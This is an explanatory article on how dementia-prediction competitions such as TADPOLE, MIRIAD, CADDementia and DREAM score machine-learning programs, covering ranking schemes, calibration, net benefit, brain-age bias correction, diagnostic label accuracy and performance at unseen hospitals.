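Suppose a program's prediction is wrong by 2 points for one patient and by 8 for another, so that its mean absolute error is 5. If its intervals were 4 and 16 points wide, with the wider one correctly marking the patient who was harder to predict, its weighted error score is 3.2. If the widths were swapped, the score would be 6.8. Making every interval ten times wider doesn't change the score, so it gives teams a reason to get the relative widths right but not the overall width.

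The overall width is the business of the coverage probability accuracy:

Coverage probability accuracy = |share of measurements inside the interval − 0.5|

A team scores 0, the best possible, if exactly half of the measurements fall inside its predicted intervals, and 0.5, the worst, if all or none of them do. A team could get a good score without knowing anything about individual patients by giving half of them an extremely wide interval and the other half an extremely narrow one.

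### Turning several tasks into one ranking

Errors in test points and errors in brain volume have different units, so TADPOLE's organisers added ranks instead. They ranked each entry separately on diagnosis (by MAUC), ADAS-Cog13 and ventricle volume (both by mean absolute error), and the lowest total won. They planned six £5,000 prizes, including one for this overall ranking. Balanced accuracy and the two measures of confidence didn't count towards any of the prizes.

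*The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2020) reports that the winning team, Frog, ranked first on diagnosis, fourth on the ADAS-Cog13 and tenth on ventricles. Its ranks added up to 15, compared with 33 for the runner-up. An entry called FortuneTellerFish-Control had the smallest error on the ADAS-Cog13 but ranked 31st and 50th on the other two tasks and finished 29th overall.

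Ranks discard the size of the gaps between entries. The best ventricle forecasts were off by 0.41% of the volume inside the skull and Frog's by 0.45%, and that small difference put Frog eight or nine places lower in the ventricle ranking. The ADAS-Cog13 counted for a third of the total even though no team's entry forecast it significantly better than random guessing.

The result can also depend on who else takes part. Suppose team A beats team B on diagnosis, and B beats A on volume. Each team's ranks add up to 3, so they tie. Then a third team enters, comes last on diagnosis and lands between B and A on volume. A's total rises to 4 while B's stays at 3, so B wins, although neither A nor B has changed its predictions.

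### What a doctor would still need to know

When a doctor tells a patient that her risk of dementia is 80%, that number should be calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 people with the same result develop dementia. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. If a program halved all its probabilities, its AUC would stay the same, but a patient with an 80% risk would be told it was 40%.

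TADPOLE's coverage measure tested calibration, but only for the two numerical forecasts. Frog scored 0.44 and 0.47, close to the worst possible, which means that nearly all or nearly none of the measurements fell inside its intervals. Frog still won because this measure did not affect the ranking.

The formulas also treat a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad, or weight them by class size. In the clinic, their relative importance depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a leaflet about exercise, but matters more if it leads to a lumbar puncture.

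Net benefit, a measure that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006, includes this judgement. It starts from the threshold probability, the risk at which a doctor would be undecided about acting. Suppose the doctor would accept four unnecessary spinal taps to find one patient with the disease. One useful tap in five corresponds to a threshold of 20%, and each false alarm then costs a quarter of what a correct flag is worth:

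Net benefit = (correct flags ÷ all patients) − (wrong flags ÷ all patients) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

At 30% prevalence, the program in the table has 510 correct flags and 210 wrong ones among 2,000 people. Its net benefit is (510 − 210 ÷ 4) ÷ 2,000, or 0.23. Tapping no one has a net benefit of 0, and tapping everyone has a net benefit of (600 − 1,400 ÷ 4) ÷ 2,000, or 0.13, so the program is better than either. At 5% prevalence its net benefit drops to 0.007, which is hardly better than tapping no one. If the doctor would accept only three unnecessary taps per patient found, rather than four, the net benefit at 5% prevalence is negative, and the clinic would do better without the program.

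The program can also do harm by missing people. In the 50% column, if a doctor would accept nine unnecessary tests to find one patient, perhaps because the test is only a blood sample, the program's net benefit is 0.42, compared with 0.44 for testing everyone. The program's accuracy is 85% in all three clinics.

None of the seven competitions up to 2019 ranked teams by net benefit, which requires organisers to name a decision and a threshold. Bron and colleagues found that the competitions were not designed around clinical decisions. MIRIAD came closest, but it addressed a decision for drug companies.

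### MIRIAD: scoring without a right answer

Nobody knew how fast the brains in the MIRIAD dataset were shrinking, since there is no way to weigh a living person's hippocampus. *Assessing atrophy measurement techniques in dementia* (Cash, Frost and colleagues, 2015) describes how the organisers ranked the programs without knowing the true rates.

Teams had 708 scans of 46 people with Alzheimer's disease and 23 healthy people, all taken on one scanner by one radiographer. Each person had up to nine visits over as long as two years, and most had two scans in a row at three of those visits. Teams measured the whole brain, the ventricles and each hippocampus on every scan, and the change between every pair of scans. They knew which scan was each person's first, but not the order of the others or who had the disease.

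Some measurements are clearly wrong even when the true values are unknown. A brain does not shrink between two scans on the same day, so the measured change should be about zero. The change from January to June and the change from June to January should be the same size with opposite signs. The loss over the first six months plus the loss over the next six should equal the loss over the year. Most programs passed these checks for the brain and the ventricles.

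For the main comparison, the organisers asked how many patients a drug company would have to recruit if it used the program to measure its drug's effect. The drug in this calculation slows shrinkage by 25%, and the trial has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. The number of patients in each of the trial's two groups is

N = 2 × [(1.960 + 0.842) ÷ (0.25 × ES)]²

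The 1.960 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. ES, the effect size, is the difference between the average yearly shrinkage of patients and of healthy people, divided by the standard deviation of the patients' rates. The healthy rate is subtracted because the drug is expected to slow only the extra shrinkage caused by disease, not normal ageing.

Suppose that patients' brains shrink 1.2 percentage points a year faster than healthy ones, and that a program measures this with a standard deviation of 0.8. The effect size is then 1.5, and a trial needs 112 patients per group. If a noisier program raises the standard deviation by 50%, to 1.2, the effect size falls to 1 and the trial needs 251 per group, more than twice as many.

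The spread comes partly from real differences in how fast patients decline, which no program can remove. The rest is measurement error, which matters less in longer trials because the real loss has had more time to build up. University College London's boundary shift integral, the program that won on the whole brain, compares two scans directly and measures how far the edge of the brain has moved. Its measurement variance was 0.19, while the other programs ranged from 0.54 to 2.53. It had a clear lead over all the others for six-month trials, but over two years its lead over several of them was no longer significant.

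The smallest estimated totals for a one-year trial were 242 patients using the whole brain, 168 using the ventricles, 190 using the left hippocampus and 158 using the right. The uncertainty was wide, ranging from 154 to 422 patients for the whole brain. For the hippocampus, trials using some programs would need up to ten times as many patients as trials using others.

This metric measures something users care about in a unit they understand, but it rewards consistency rather than accuracy. A program that exaggerated every patient's shrinkage by the same factor would get the same trial size. On the same scans, some programs measured the average hippocampus as more than twice as large as others did, probably because teams drew its borders differently. The French institute INRIA had the best result on the right hippocampus, although its program also found shrinkage between scans taken on the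 same day.

Teams could also gain from the set-up, since up to twelve scans were available per person and some programs used all of them to steady each measurement. The hypothetical trial has only two scans per person, so Cash and colleagues warn that a real one might need more participants than estimated. The ventricles gave the most consistent results, but their size also changes with how much a person has drunk. They widen at similar rates in several kinds of dementia, so a program that measures a drug's effect well may not be useful for diagnosis.

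### The Predictive Analytics Competition: the pull towards the middle

*Predicting Chronological Age From Structural Neuroimaging* (Fisch, Leenings et al., 2021) describes the two tasks of the 2019 competition. Both required teams to predict the ages of healthy people aged 17 to 89 from brain scans with the lowest possible mean absolute error. The second also required that the errors not depend on age.

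The additional task was necessary because programs with low errors systematically overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. *Mind the gap* (de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues, 2022) explains this with an extreme case. If scans contained no information about age, a program's best strategy would be to guess the group's median age for everyone. It would then overestimate the age of every young person and underestimate the age of every old person.

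Real scans do contain information, but not enough to determine an exact age. Suppose a scan looks typical of people between 70 and 85. The average age in the competition's data was 36, so there were probably more people near 70 than near 85, and the safest guess is somewhere in the low seventies. That guess is far too low for an 84-year-old. *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* (Treder, Shock and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary regression pulls predictions toward the average in this way, so the error is not a fault of particular programs.

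This error in predicted age is a problem for dementia research because it makes older people's brains look younger than they are, and older people are most at risk. A researcher who compares the gap between predicted and real age with memory scores, for example, may also find a link that exists only because both change with age.

In the second task, the organisers accepted only entries whose errors had a rank correlation with age between −0.1 and 0.1. *Optimising a Simple Fully Convolutional Network for Accurate Brain Age Prediction* (Gong, Beckmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry that won both tasks. Its errors initially had a correlation of −0.39 with age. The team fitted a straight line relating error to age in people of known age whom they had left out of training, then used the line to stretch their predictions for the test set.

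For example, if predictions follow the line 0.9 × age + 3.6, a typical 80-year-old gets 75.6 and a typical 20-year-old gets 21.6. Subtracting 3.6 and dividing by 0.9 corrects both, but the division also enlarges every other error by a ninth. For Gong and colleagues, the correction nearly eliminated the correlation between error and age, and raised the mean absolute error only from 2.90 to 2.95 years. The second-best entries had errors of 3.09 years in the first task and 3.80 in the second, so the winners' lead grew from about two months to ten. Weaker programs lose more accuracy from the correction because they rely more on guessing near the middle of the age range.

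Outside competitions, some researchers apply this correction using the true ages of the people they are testing, which can make a useless program look accurate. If a program predicts 36 for everyone, its error is always 36 minus the true age, so a correction that removes the link between error and age returns each person's exact age. De Lange and colleagues deliberately made programs worse by shuffling the ages of up to 75% of the people in their data, and found that corrected scores still suggested high accuracy. Competition teams could not apply the correction this way because they did not have the test ages.

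Treder and colleagues consider one common version of the correction invalid because it adjusts the true ages instead of the predictions. That version gives lower errors, and *Mapping the brain-web morphology to characterise ageing and cognitive impairment* adopts it for that reason after comparing three corrections.

The error also depends on whom the organisers include. If everyone is of a similar age, a guess near the middle of the range is never far off. The winners' type of network had an error of 2.20 years on UK Biobank, whose volunteers were aged 44 to 80. This does not mean that it worked better there than in a contest with people aged 17 to 90.

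All the test scans came from healthy people, so the competition could not show whether the most accurate program is also the best at noticing disease. Fisch and colleagues discuss the possibility that a good enough program could learn to recognise a diseased brain and still give the person's real age, which would remove the gap between predicted and real age that doctors want to see. They add that nobody had yet observed this. *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* points out that a single patient's scan is not enough to estimate the pull toward the average age, so a clinic would need a correction from a large separate group of people.

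### Who decides the right answer?

The diagnosis competitions use a clinician's opinion as the reference standard and give a program points for agreeing with it, whereas age estimation uses a birth date.

Only an autopsy shows how accurate the clinical opinion is. In *Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease*, Beach and colleagues (2012) compared clinical diagnoses with autopsy findings at specialist centres in the United States. The sensitivity of the clinical diagnosis was 70.9 to 87.3%, depending on how strictly they defined the disease in life and under the microscope. Its specificity was only 44.3 to 70.8%, so at the lower end more than half of the people without the disease in their brains had received the diagnosis. In *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil*, sensitivity was 83% and specificity 47% among 287 people with dementia.

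A typical error is to miss a second disease. Lewy bodies, which are clumps of another protein, cause a dementia that can resemble Alzheimer's. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* reports on 1,020 people with Lewy bodies throughout the cortex. Doctors had not recognised the disease in 601 of them, 483 of whom had a main diagnosis of Alzheimer's.

*On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* covers 1,262 people whose symptoms were still very mild and who later had an autopsy. If anyone with Alzheimer's changes in the brain counts as a case, with or without Lewy bodies, the clinicians' diagnosis matched the autopsy in 799 people, or 63%. In a competition that used these diagnoses as labels, a program that predicted every autopsy correctly would score 63%, while one that reproduced every diagnosis, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

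That overstates the problem a little, because some of these people may have developed the disease between the visit and their death. At the mild dementia stage, the match was 82%. In either case, a program near the top of such a leaderboard may have learned how doctors decide, including their mistakes.

Doctors also disagree with one another. In the small study *Improving the identification of dementia with Lewy bodies*, agreement between raters had a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Characteristics of patients misdiagnosed with Alzheimer's disease and their medication use* reports that some American research centres leave the diagnosis to a panel and others to a single physician. Bron and colleagues found that none of the seven competitions had checked how well clinicians would agree on the test cases, so nobody knows what the highest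 meaningful score was.

Tests for amyloid and tau have changed the meaning of "Alzheimer's". In 2024 a working group of the Alzheimer's Association defined the disease by its biology, so an abnormal result on an accurate enough test is sufficient for the diagnosis, even without symptoms. The International Working Group, another panel of experts, requires symptoms as well as an abnormal test, and regards most people who have only the abnormal test as at risk.

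Either definition would change many of the labels that programs have learned from. ADNI volunteers who had dementia but no amyloid would no longer be labeled as having Alzheimer's disease, and the MCI class would split almost in half. Under the Alzheimer's Association's definition, some of the cognitively normal volunteers would be labeled as having the disease. Among the seven early competitions, only DREAM scored teams on predicting whether people had amyloid, and no team did better than chance at it.

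The new tests help to establish which disease a person has, but clinicians still decide between normal, MCI and dementia. A positive test also does not prove that Alzheimer's disease explains the symptoms. In the autopsy study of people with very mild symptoms, 326 of the 1,262 had both Alzheimer's changes and Lewy bodies.

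## How well do the programs diagnose patients at hospitals they have not seen?

Most of the high accuracy figures for dementia programs come from tests on people in the same study that supplied the training data. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review from August 2026, covers 278 studies, about 92% of which used a single database, most often ADNI. The median accuracy was about 93.5% among the studies that tried to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition.

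A hospital that adopts a program has different patients and scanners from those used for its training data. The useful test is therefore external validation, in which researchers try the finished program on patients from a study or hospital that supplied none of that data. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a November 2026 review, rates a test in an independent health system as more informative than another internal benchmark. CADDementia came close to this kind of test in 2014.

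### CADDementia: three hospitals and 30 labelled scans

For the competition described in *Standardized evaluation of algorithms for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (Bron, Smits and colleagues, 2015), the organisers collected T1-weighted scans of 384 people from hospitals in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Porto. They released 30 scans with diagnoses (12 normal, 9 mild cognitive impairment, 9 Alzheimer's disease) and withheld the diagnoses for the other 354. Teams also received each person's age, sex and hospital, and they knew that the three classes were about equal in size.

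The organisers kept the training set small because a hospital that adopts a program may have few labelled scans of its own. Teams could add any other data, and all but two of the programs trained on ADNI.

The organisers invited about 100 research groups. Eighty-one teams registered, 47 signed up for the data, and 15 entered a total of 29 programs. The organisers therefore warn that the best programs of 2014 may not have been among the entries.

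The winning program classified 223 of the 354 people (63.0%) correctly and had an MAUC of 0.788. Random guessing would get about 33% right, and calling everyone normal would get 36%. The program in the middle of the ranking scored 53.4%, and two of the 29 programs did no better than guessing.

### How the winning program worked

The winner came from Lauge Sørensen and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen, the group whose entry also did well in MCI Neuroimaging. Their program went through these steps for each scan:

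1. FreeSurfer measured the volumes of seven structures, including the hippocampus and the ventricles, and the thickness of the cortex in five regions.
2. A second program measured the hippocampus again. It compared small patches of the scan with patches from 40 scans on which people had outlined the hippocampus by hand, and drew the new outline from the patches that matched.
3. A classifier scored the shape of each hippocampus. The team had trained it on people with AD and healthy people from ADNI and from AIBL, an Australian study of ageing, so the score showed how closely the shape resembled that of an AD patient.
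4. Another classifier did the same for texture, the fine pattern of light and dark inside the hippocampus.
5. The program divided volumes by the size of the skull's interior and expressed every measurement relative to people of the same age.
6. Linear discriminant analysis turned the measurements into a diagnosis. It treats each class as a cloud of points with its own centre and assumes that all the clouds have the same spread. A new person goes to the class with the nearest centre, after an allowance for how much the measurements vary and how they vary together.

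The training data came from 679 people. Each scan took about 19 hours to process, 18 of them in FreeSurfer.

The team also had to tell the classifier how common each class was, because a borderline scan should go to the more common class. They entered two versions. The winning version assumed that the three classes were equally common. The other assumed one-eighth normal, three-eighths MCI and one-half AD, the proportions that worked best on the 30 local scans, and came second with 59.9%. Both had the same MAUC, so they differed mainly in where they drew the lines between classes. The teams knew that the classes in this test set were about equal, but a clinic would have to work out its own proportions.

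### MCI was the hardest class

The winner's results were very uneven. The AUC column shows how well it separated each class from the other two.

| Clinical diagnosis | People | Classified correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 129 | 125 (96.9%) | 0.863 |
| MCI | 122 | 35 (28.7%) | 0.631 |
| AD | 103 | 63 (61.2%) | 0.875 |

The winning program raised very few false alarms about healthy people, but it missed two in five of the AD patients and most of the people with MCI. Other programs recognised more MCI but did worse on other classes. The entry by Abdulkadir and colleagues classified 80 of the 122 people with MCI correctly, but only 59 of the 129 normal people. Nineteen programs supplied probabilities, and for 18 of them MCI had the lowest AUC of the three classes. No program exceeded the winner's AUC of 0.631 for MCI, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

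Nobody beat 63.0% before the competition closed. CADDementia's *Results of the participating algorithms* lists 14 later entries, the best of which scored 56.8% in November 2016. The last entry dates from November 2017, so the list includes no neural networks built since then. A newer program might do better on the same scans.

### Why the best score was only 63%

The number of classes probably matters most. A third class would have lowered the CADDementia scores even without any change of hospital. The test set had 232 people who were either normal or had AD, and the winner labelled 188 of them (81%) correctly. Earlier papers had reported 80 to 90% for telling AD from normal, although the winner reached 81% partly by rarely choosing MCI. People with MCI account for 87 of its 131 errors. *Machine learning of neuroimaging to diagnose cognitive impairment and dementia* (2018), a review of 111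 studies, found the same gap between the two-way and three-way tasks. In MCI Neuroimaging, where training and test patients all came from ADNI, the winner got 61.9% on four classes.

The effect of a lack of local training data is harder to judge. When accuracy is measured on 30 scans, one patient changes it by more than three percentage points. Three teams each entered two versions of their program, one of them adjusted using the 30 scans, so comparing the versions shows how much the adjustment changed the results.

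| Team | What the team adjusted | Accuracy on the 30 local scans, before and after | Accuracy on the 354 test scans, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sørensen | Assumed size of each class | 73%, 80% | 63.0%, 59.9% |
| Wachinger | Choice of measurements | 77%, 80% | 54.0%, 53.7% |
| Routier | Thresholds between classes | 50%, 73% | 49.2%, 48.3% |

All three adjustments raised the score on the local scans and slightly lowered it on the test patients. The losses are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain. The only program trained on just the 30 scans came twentieth, with 49.7%. A few hundred local scans might have helped, but the competition did not test that.

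Training on ADNI may also have reduced accuracy. The other program that did not train on ADNI, by Franke and Gaser, learned to estimate age from scans of 561 healthy people. It diagnosed patients by how far their estimated age exceeded their actual age, using cut-offs that the team set on the 30 local scans. It came sixth with 56.2%, ahead of most of the programs trained on hundreds of ADNI patients. One entry is weak evidence, but it suggests that those patients gave the other teams no great advantage.

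The clearest difference between ADNI and the test set was age. The AD patients in CADDementia averaged 66, about ten years younger than those in the ADNI data that many teams used. The organisers said the patients were younger partly because Amsterdam and Rotterdam are specialist centres for dementia that starts early. A program that has learned what a healthy 75-year-old brain looks like can mistake the shrunken brain of a 62-year-old for a normal one. Eight of the 15 teams corrected for age.

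| | Amsterdam | Rotterdam | Porto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scans | 166 | 161 | 27 |
| Average age | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Scanner maker | GE | GE | Siemens |
| Normal group | Clinic patients with complaints but normal findings | Healthy volunteers | Healthy volunteers |
| Programs' scores, compared with their overall scores | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Mostly higher |

Age does not seem to be the main problem, since Amsterdam had the youngest patients but slightly better results than Rotterdam. It is also unclear whether correcting for age helps. The organisers' own program, entered outside the ranking, scored 58.5% in its original form and 51.4% in a version labelled "age-sex". In Rotterdam, people with MCI were on average almost eight years older than the normal group, so a program that removed the effect of age may have lost useful information.

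The scanner explanation is the hardest to test, because 354 of the 384 scans came from GE machines. The programs did best on Porto's Siemens scans, but there were only 27 of them, and the organisers think Porto had picked rather clear-cut cases. Hospital, scanner, age and the choice of healthy people all vary together in this data, so the competition can show that the programs scored lower than in published studies, but not how much each factor contributed.

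### DREAM: a forecast that hardly lost accuracy

In DREAM's third task, the only one that used brain scans, teams trained on ADNI and then estimated the MMSE score and diagnosis of people in AddNeuroMed, a European study, from MRI, age, sex, education and genes. In preliminary results, the best diagnosis program reached 60.2% accuracy on the same three classes as CADDementia. With only about a hundred people in each test set, the true figure could easily be nine points higher or lower. Still, the best accuracy was about the same in both competitions, where teams trained mostly on ADNI and were tested on European patients.

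The first task was to forecast how much a person's MMSE score would change over 24 months. The teams again trained on ADNI, and the organisers tested the forecasts on people from two American studies of ageing, the Religious Orders Study and the Memory and Aging Project. *COMPASS* (2016), by Zhu, Panwar and colleagues, describes their winning program, which used the person's variants of APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease, along with age, sex, education and the first MMSE score, but no scans.

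The forecasts had a Pearson correlation of 0.38 with the outcome in 587 people, so they account for about 15% of the variation between people. Zhu and colleagues give 587 as the number of people in the evaluation, but the review of the seven competitions lists 1,762 as test data for this task.

The program did only slightly worse at new hospitals than within ADNI, where Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 using the same kinds of input. This may be because inputs such as date of birth and gene tests do not depend on the make of scanner. Its accuracy was also already low. Within ADNI's MCI group, the people whose future is most uncertain, the correlation was only 0.09, which made the forecast almost worthless for them. Much of the overall correlation probably comes from the diagnosis people already had. In ADNI, 60 of 107 people with AD lost at least three MMSE points in two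 years, against 2 of 152 normal people, a difference a doctor would expect without the program.

Zhu and colleagues later added two summary scores from ADNI's memory and reasoning tests, which raised the correlation in the MCI group to 0.44. They measured that improvement only within ADNI.

### New scanners: the white matter challenge

A program can score lower on diagnosis at a new hospital because the scanners or patients are different, or because the doctors apply the labels differently. Labels are less of a problem when the task is to outline something visible on the scan, because a person can draw the correct answer on the image.

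*Standardized Assessment of Automatic Segmentation of White Matter Hyperintensities* (Kuijf, Biesbroek and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2017 competition to outline white matter hyperintensities, the bright patches of small vessel disease. The patients came from memory clinics in Utrecht, Amsterdam and Singapore. Teams trained their programs on 60 scans from three scanners, one in each city. Of the 110 test scans, 90 came from the same three scanners and 20 from two others in Amsterdam. Twenty teams submitted programs as software containers, which the organisers ran without identifying the scanner used for each scan.

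The main measure of overlap was the Dice score, which is 0 if the program's outline and the reference outline do not overlap and 1 if they match exactly. The winning program, sysu_media, averaged 0.80. Two trained people who independently outlined the training scans scored 0.77 and 0.79, so the best programs were about as good as a trained person on this task.

Kuijf and colleagues also ranked the programs by consistency, measured by how much each program's median result differed between the five scanners. This changed the order a great deal. The table's last column gives the share of individual patches that each program found.

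| Team | Overall place | Place for consistency | Patches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| sysu_media | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| nic-vicorob | 4 | 11 | 75% |
| lrde | 7 | 17 | 63% |
| ipmi-bern | 9 | 1 | 44% |
| knight | 15 | 4 | 25% |

The program from the team lrde ranked reasonably well overall, but a hospital with a different scanner could get quite different results from it. The program from knight performed consistently across scanners but missed three-quarters of the patches. Only sysu_media was near the top in both overall ranking and consistency across scanners.

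This was a fairly easy test on new scanners. Each unseen machine contributed ten scans, and both were in a hospital that had supplied training data from another machine. The organisers had also resliced the most detailed images to the same 3-millimetre thickness as the others, which removed one of the differences between scanners found in practice. Even so, Kuijf and colleagues conclude that not all the methods generalise to unseen scanners.

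One team, k2, tried to deal with the problem directly with a program that first predicted which scanner had made the image, then combined a model for that scanner with a model trained on all of them. It came fifth overall and eighth for consistency, so the idea did not give it an obvious advantage. The organisers got more consistent results than any single entry by merging the outlines from the four best programs, weighting each one by its estimated reliability.

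### The same program in ADNI and in Dutch memory clinics

Measuring the loss of accuracy directly requires testing the same program on people from the study it learned from and on patients from elsewhere. Some of CADDementia's organisers did this in *Cross-Cohort Generalizability of Deep and Conventional Machine Learning for MRI-based Diagnosis* (Bron, Klein and colleagues, 2020). They trained programs on 336 people with AD and 520 controls from ADNI, and also tested them on patients from the memory clinics of the eight Dutch university hospitals.

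The study compared two kinds of program. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates two groups with the widest margin. A convolutional neural network learns from the training scans which image patterns to use. For the second task in the table, the same programs were given scans of people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), and a scan that looked like Alzheimer's disease (AD) counted as a prediction of dementia. The table shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), with its 95% confidence interval in brackets.

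| Task | Program | ADNI | Dutch clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD or not | Support vector machine | 0.940 (0.924–0.955) | 0.896 (0.855–0.932) |
| AD or not | Neural network | 0.933 (0.918–0.948) | 0.876 (0.836–0.913) |
| Will MCI become dementia? | Support vector machine | 0.756 (0.720–0.788) | 0.665 (0.576–0.760) |
| Will MCI become dementia? | Neural network | 0.742 (0.709–0.776) | 0.702 (0.624–0.786) |

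Bron and colleagues call this a minor drop, which is fair for the first task. But the program puts 6 in 100 pairs of a patient and a control in the wrong order at 0.940, and about 10 in 100 at 0.896. On the second task, the support vector machine did significantly better than the network in ADNI and would have ranked above it on a leaderboard built on that data, but the two did not differ significantly in the Dutch patients.

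The Dutch results on MCI are uncertain because only 48 of the 139 patients developed dementia. Follow-up also varied between patients, while ADNI's converters all had three years to convert.

The figure for diagnosis may be a little too high. The Dutch AD patients averaged 73 years and the Dutch controls 63, whereas in ADNI the two groups were almost the same age. A program could therefore get some Dutch pairs right just by recognising the older brain. Bron and colleagues corrected for head size but do not describe any correction for age. They also tested only people with subjective complaints, MCI or AD, and left out the other dementias seen in memory clinics.

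Other researchers have found much larger drops. *Alzheimer's disease diagnosis support for brain perfusion SPECT scans* cites a study by Klöppel and colleagues in which a support vector machine trained on ADNI had an AUC of 0.96 there and 0.76 in a memory clinic. Bron and colleagues suggest that the size of the drop depends on how similar the two groups of patients are. Their Dutch biobank used similar diagnostic criteria and standard cognitive tests to ADNI, while the studies with severe drops had larger differences in which patients they included. The loss therefore varies, and a hospital cannot assume that its own will be small.

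### Scans from ordinary hospital care

The Dutch patients had all joined a research biobank. In *Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI and linked healthcare data*, Reel, Al-Wasity and colleagues (2026) used scans that doctors in two regions of Scotland had ordered during routine care. They linked the scans to health records, found 259 people who received a dementia diagnosis within about six years, and matched each with someone of the same age and sex who was not diagnosed.

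A support vector machine distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.71 and an accuracy of 66.8%. It correctly identified 58% of the people who later had dementia and 75% of those who did not. Age may have helped the program with the Dutch patients, but it could not help here because of the matching.

Reel and colleagues trained and tested on the same 518 people by cross-validation, so these figures do not measure a drop in performance. They show roughly how well a program performs when trained on routine scans, and that performance is rather modest. The task was also harder than diagnosis, because the patients had not yet been diagnosed when they were scanned. Half of the people in the study went on to develop dementia. The proportion is far lower across a whole radiology department, so a larger share of the program's warnings there would be false.

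Reel and colleagues also tried leaving some scans unclassified. When the program classified only the 35% of scans furthest from its decision boundary, accuracy rose to about 80%. That might be more useful to a clinic than a guess about every patient, but they tried out the cut-offs on the same people used to measure accuracy, so the 80% may be somewhat optimistic. It is not yet known whether the method works outside Tayside and Fife.

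### Can harmonisation or local retraining recover the loss?

Harmonisation means making scans or measurements from different machines comparable before a program uses them, partly through image processing. In the Dutch study, Bron and colleagues evened out the brightness of each scan, aligned it to a standard brain, and in one version converted it into a map of grey matter. In ADNI, using the maps raised the support vector machine's AUC from 0.801 to 0.940 and the network's from 0.898 to 0.933. The maps also improved the diagnoses of the Dutch patients, but the gap in performance between ADNI and the Dutch clinics remained.

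Researchers can also harmonise the measurements. Suppose healthy 70-year-olds have an average hippocampus of 7,200 cubic millimetres on one scanner and 7,000 on another. Adding 200 to every measurement from the second scanner makes them comparable. The correction goes wrong if the people on the two scanners differ in health. If the second scanner is in a memory clinic and its patients have smaller hippocampi, adding 200 hides some of the shrinkage that the program should detect. A hospital therefore needs scans of comparable people, preferably healthy, from its own machine, but most hospitals rarely scan healthy people.

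Even a good correction for the scanner cannot change which patients a hospital sees or how its doctors use the label MCI. In the Finnish comparison of Kuopio's hospital scans with ADNI, for example, a gap remained after adjusting for scanner.

Retraining deals with both problems in principle, because the program learns from the hospital's own patients. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which researchers take a program already trained on a large dataset and continue training it on a smaller local one. *Advances in artificial intelligence-driven MRI research in Alzheimer's disease*, a review from October 2026, describes this as widely adopted. It is less clear how much local training helps. The 30 local scans in CADDementia did not help the three teams whose versions can be compared. Reel and colleagues did not run an ADNI-trained program on the Scottish scans, so the gain from local training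 there is unknown.

Getting enough local data is itself a problem. *Federated Fine-tuning of SAM-Med3D for MRI-based Dementia Classification* (2025) describes one possible solution. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the program on its own scans and shares only the changes to the program, so the scans stay at the hospital. The researchers treated six collections, with 6,076 scans in total, as if they were six hospitals. One was the Dutch biobank that Bron and colleagues had used for testing. The program had to distinguish people with dementia from cognitively normal people, without an MCI class.

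Federated training still needs usable scans with a diagnosis attached, and hospitals have these for only some of their dementia patients. Reel and colleagues started with 3,477 people with dementia in the Scottish records. Of these, 495 had a suitable type of scan on file, and 259 remained after the team checked the images.

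## Can the best programs forecast who will decline?

A doctor who diagnoses MCI cannot tell the patient whether she will have dementia in two years, so a reliable forecast would give the doctor more information than a diagnosis program does. Of the dementia competitions, TADPOLE tested such forecasts most thoroughly.

### Forecasts made before the data existed

Competition organisers usually have the answers in advance and must keep teams from finding them, but in TADPOLE the answers did not exist when teams submitted their forecasts. Marinescu and colleagues closed entries on 15 November 2017 and scored them on visits that ADNI volunteers made between January 2018 and April 2019. Teams therefore could not look up the diagnoses or adjust their programs to the test scans, and the organisers could not pick convenient cases. The organisers also published the scoring rules before they analysed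 the results, and allowed each participant at most three entries. Teams could practise on a separate leaderboard built from older ADNI visits.

| Data set | Contents | People |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | For training: everyone with at least two ADNI visits | 1,667 |
| D2 | Full histories of the volunteers whose future the teams had to forecast | 896 |
| D3 | Only the latest visit of the same volunteers, with fewer measurements | 896 |
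| D4 | The test: visits after 1 January 2018 | 219 |

In their review, Bron and colleagues report 1,737 people in the training data, slightly more than the organisers' count. The people in D2 also appear in D1, so a program could learn from earlier data on the people whose future it had to forecast. It would not have that advantage with a new patient in a clinic.

Teams forecast the probability that each person would be normal, have MCI or have AD. They also forecast the person's score on the ADAS-Cog13, where a higher score means worse thinking, and the volume of the ventricles as a percentage of the volume inside the skull. Nobody knew when a volunteer would next come in, so teams made forecasts for every month over five years, and the organisers scored only the months with a visit. The test visits came about 1.4 years after the last known data.

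Thirty-three teams from 12 countries submitted 92 sets of forecasts, 58 based on the full histories and 34 on the single visits. Most of the teams came from universities and drug companies, and a few came from schools.

The organisers had expected about 330 people to return in time, but only 219 did, and they provided 150 MRI scans. The forecasts for the other 677 people could not be checked. If people who were declining came back less often, the group used to score the forecasts was healthier than the full group the teams had made forecasts for.

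### Results against simple methods

The organisers also entered simple baselines. One repeats each person's last known diagnosis and measurements. Another, the mixed-effects model, fits one straight line to how scores change with age across the whole group. It shifts that line up or down to match each person's earlier scores, then predicts the diagnosis from the forecast score.

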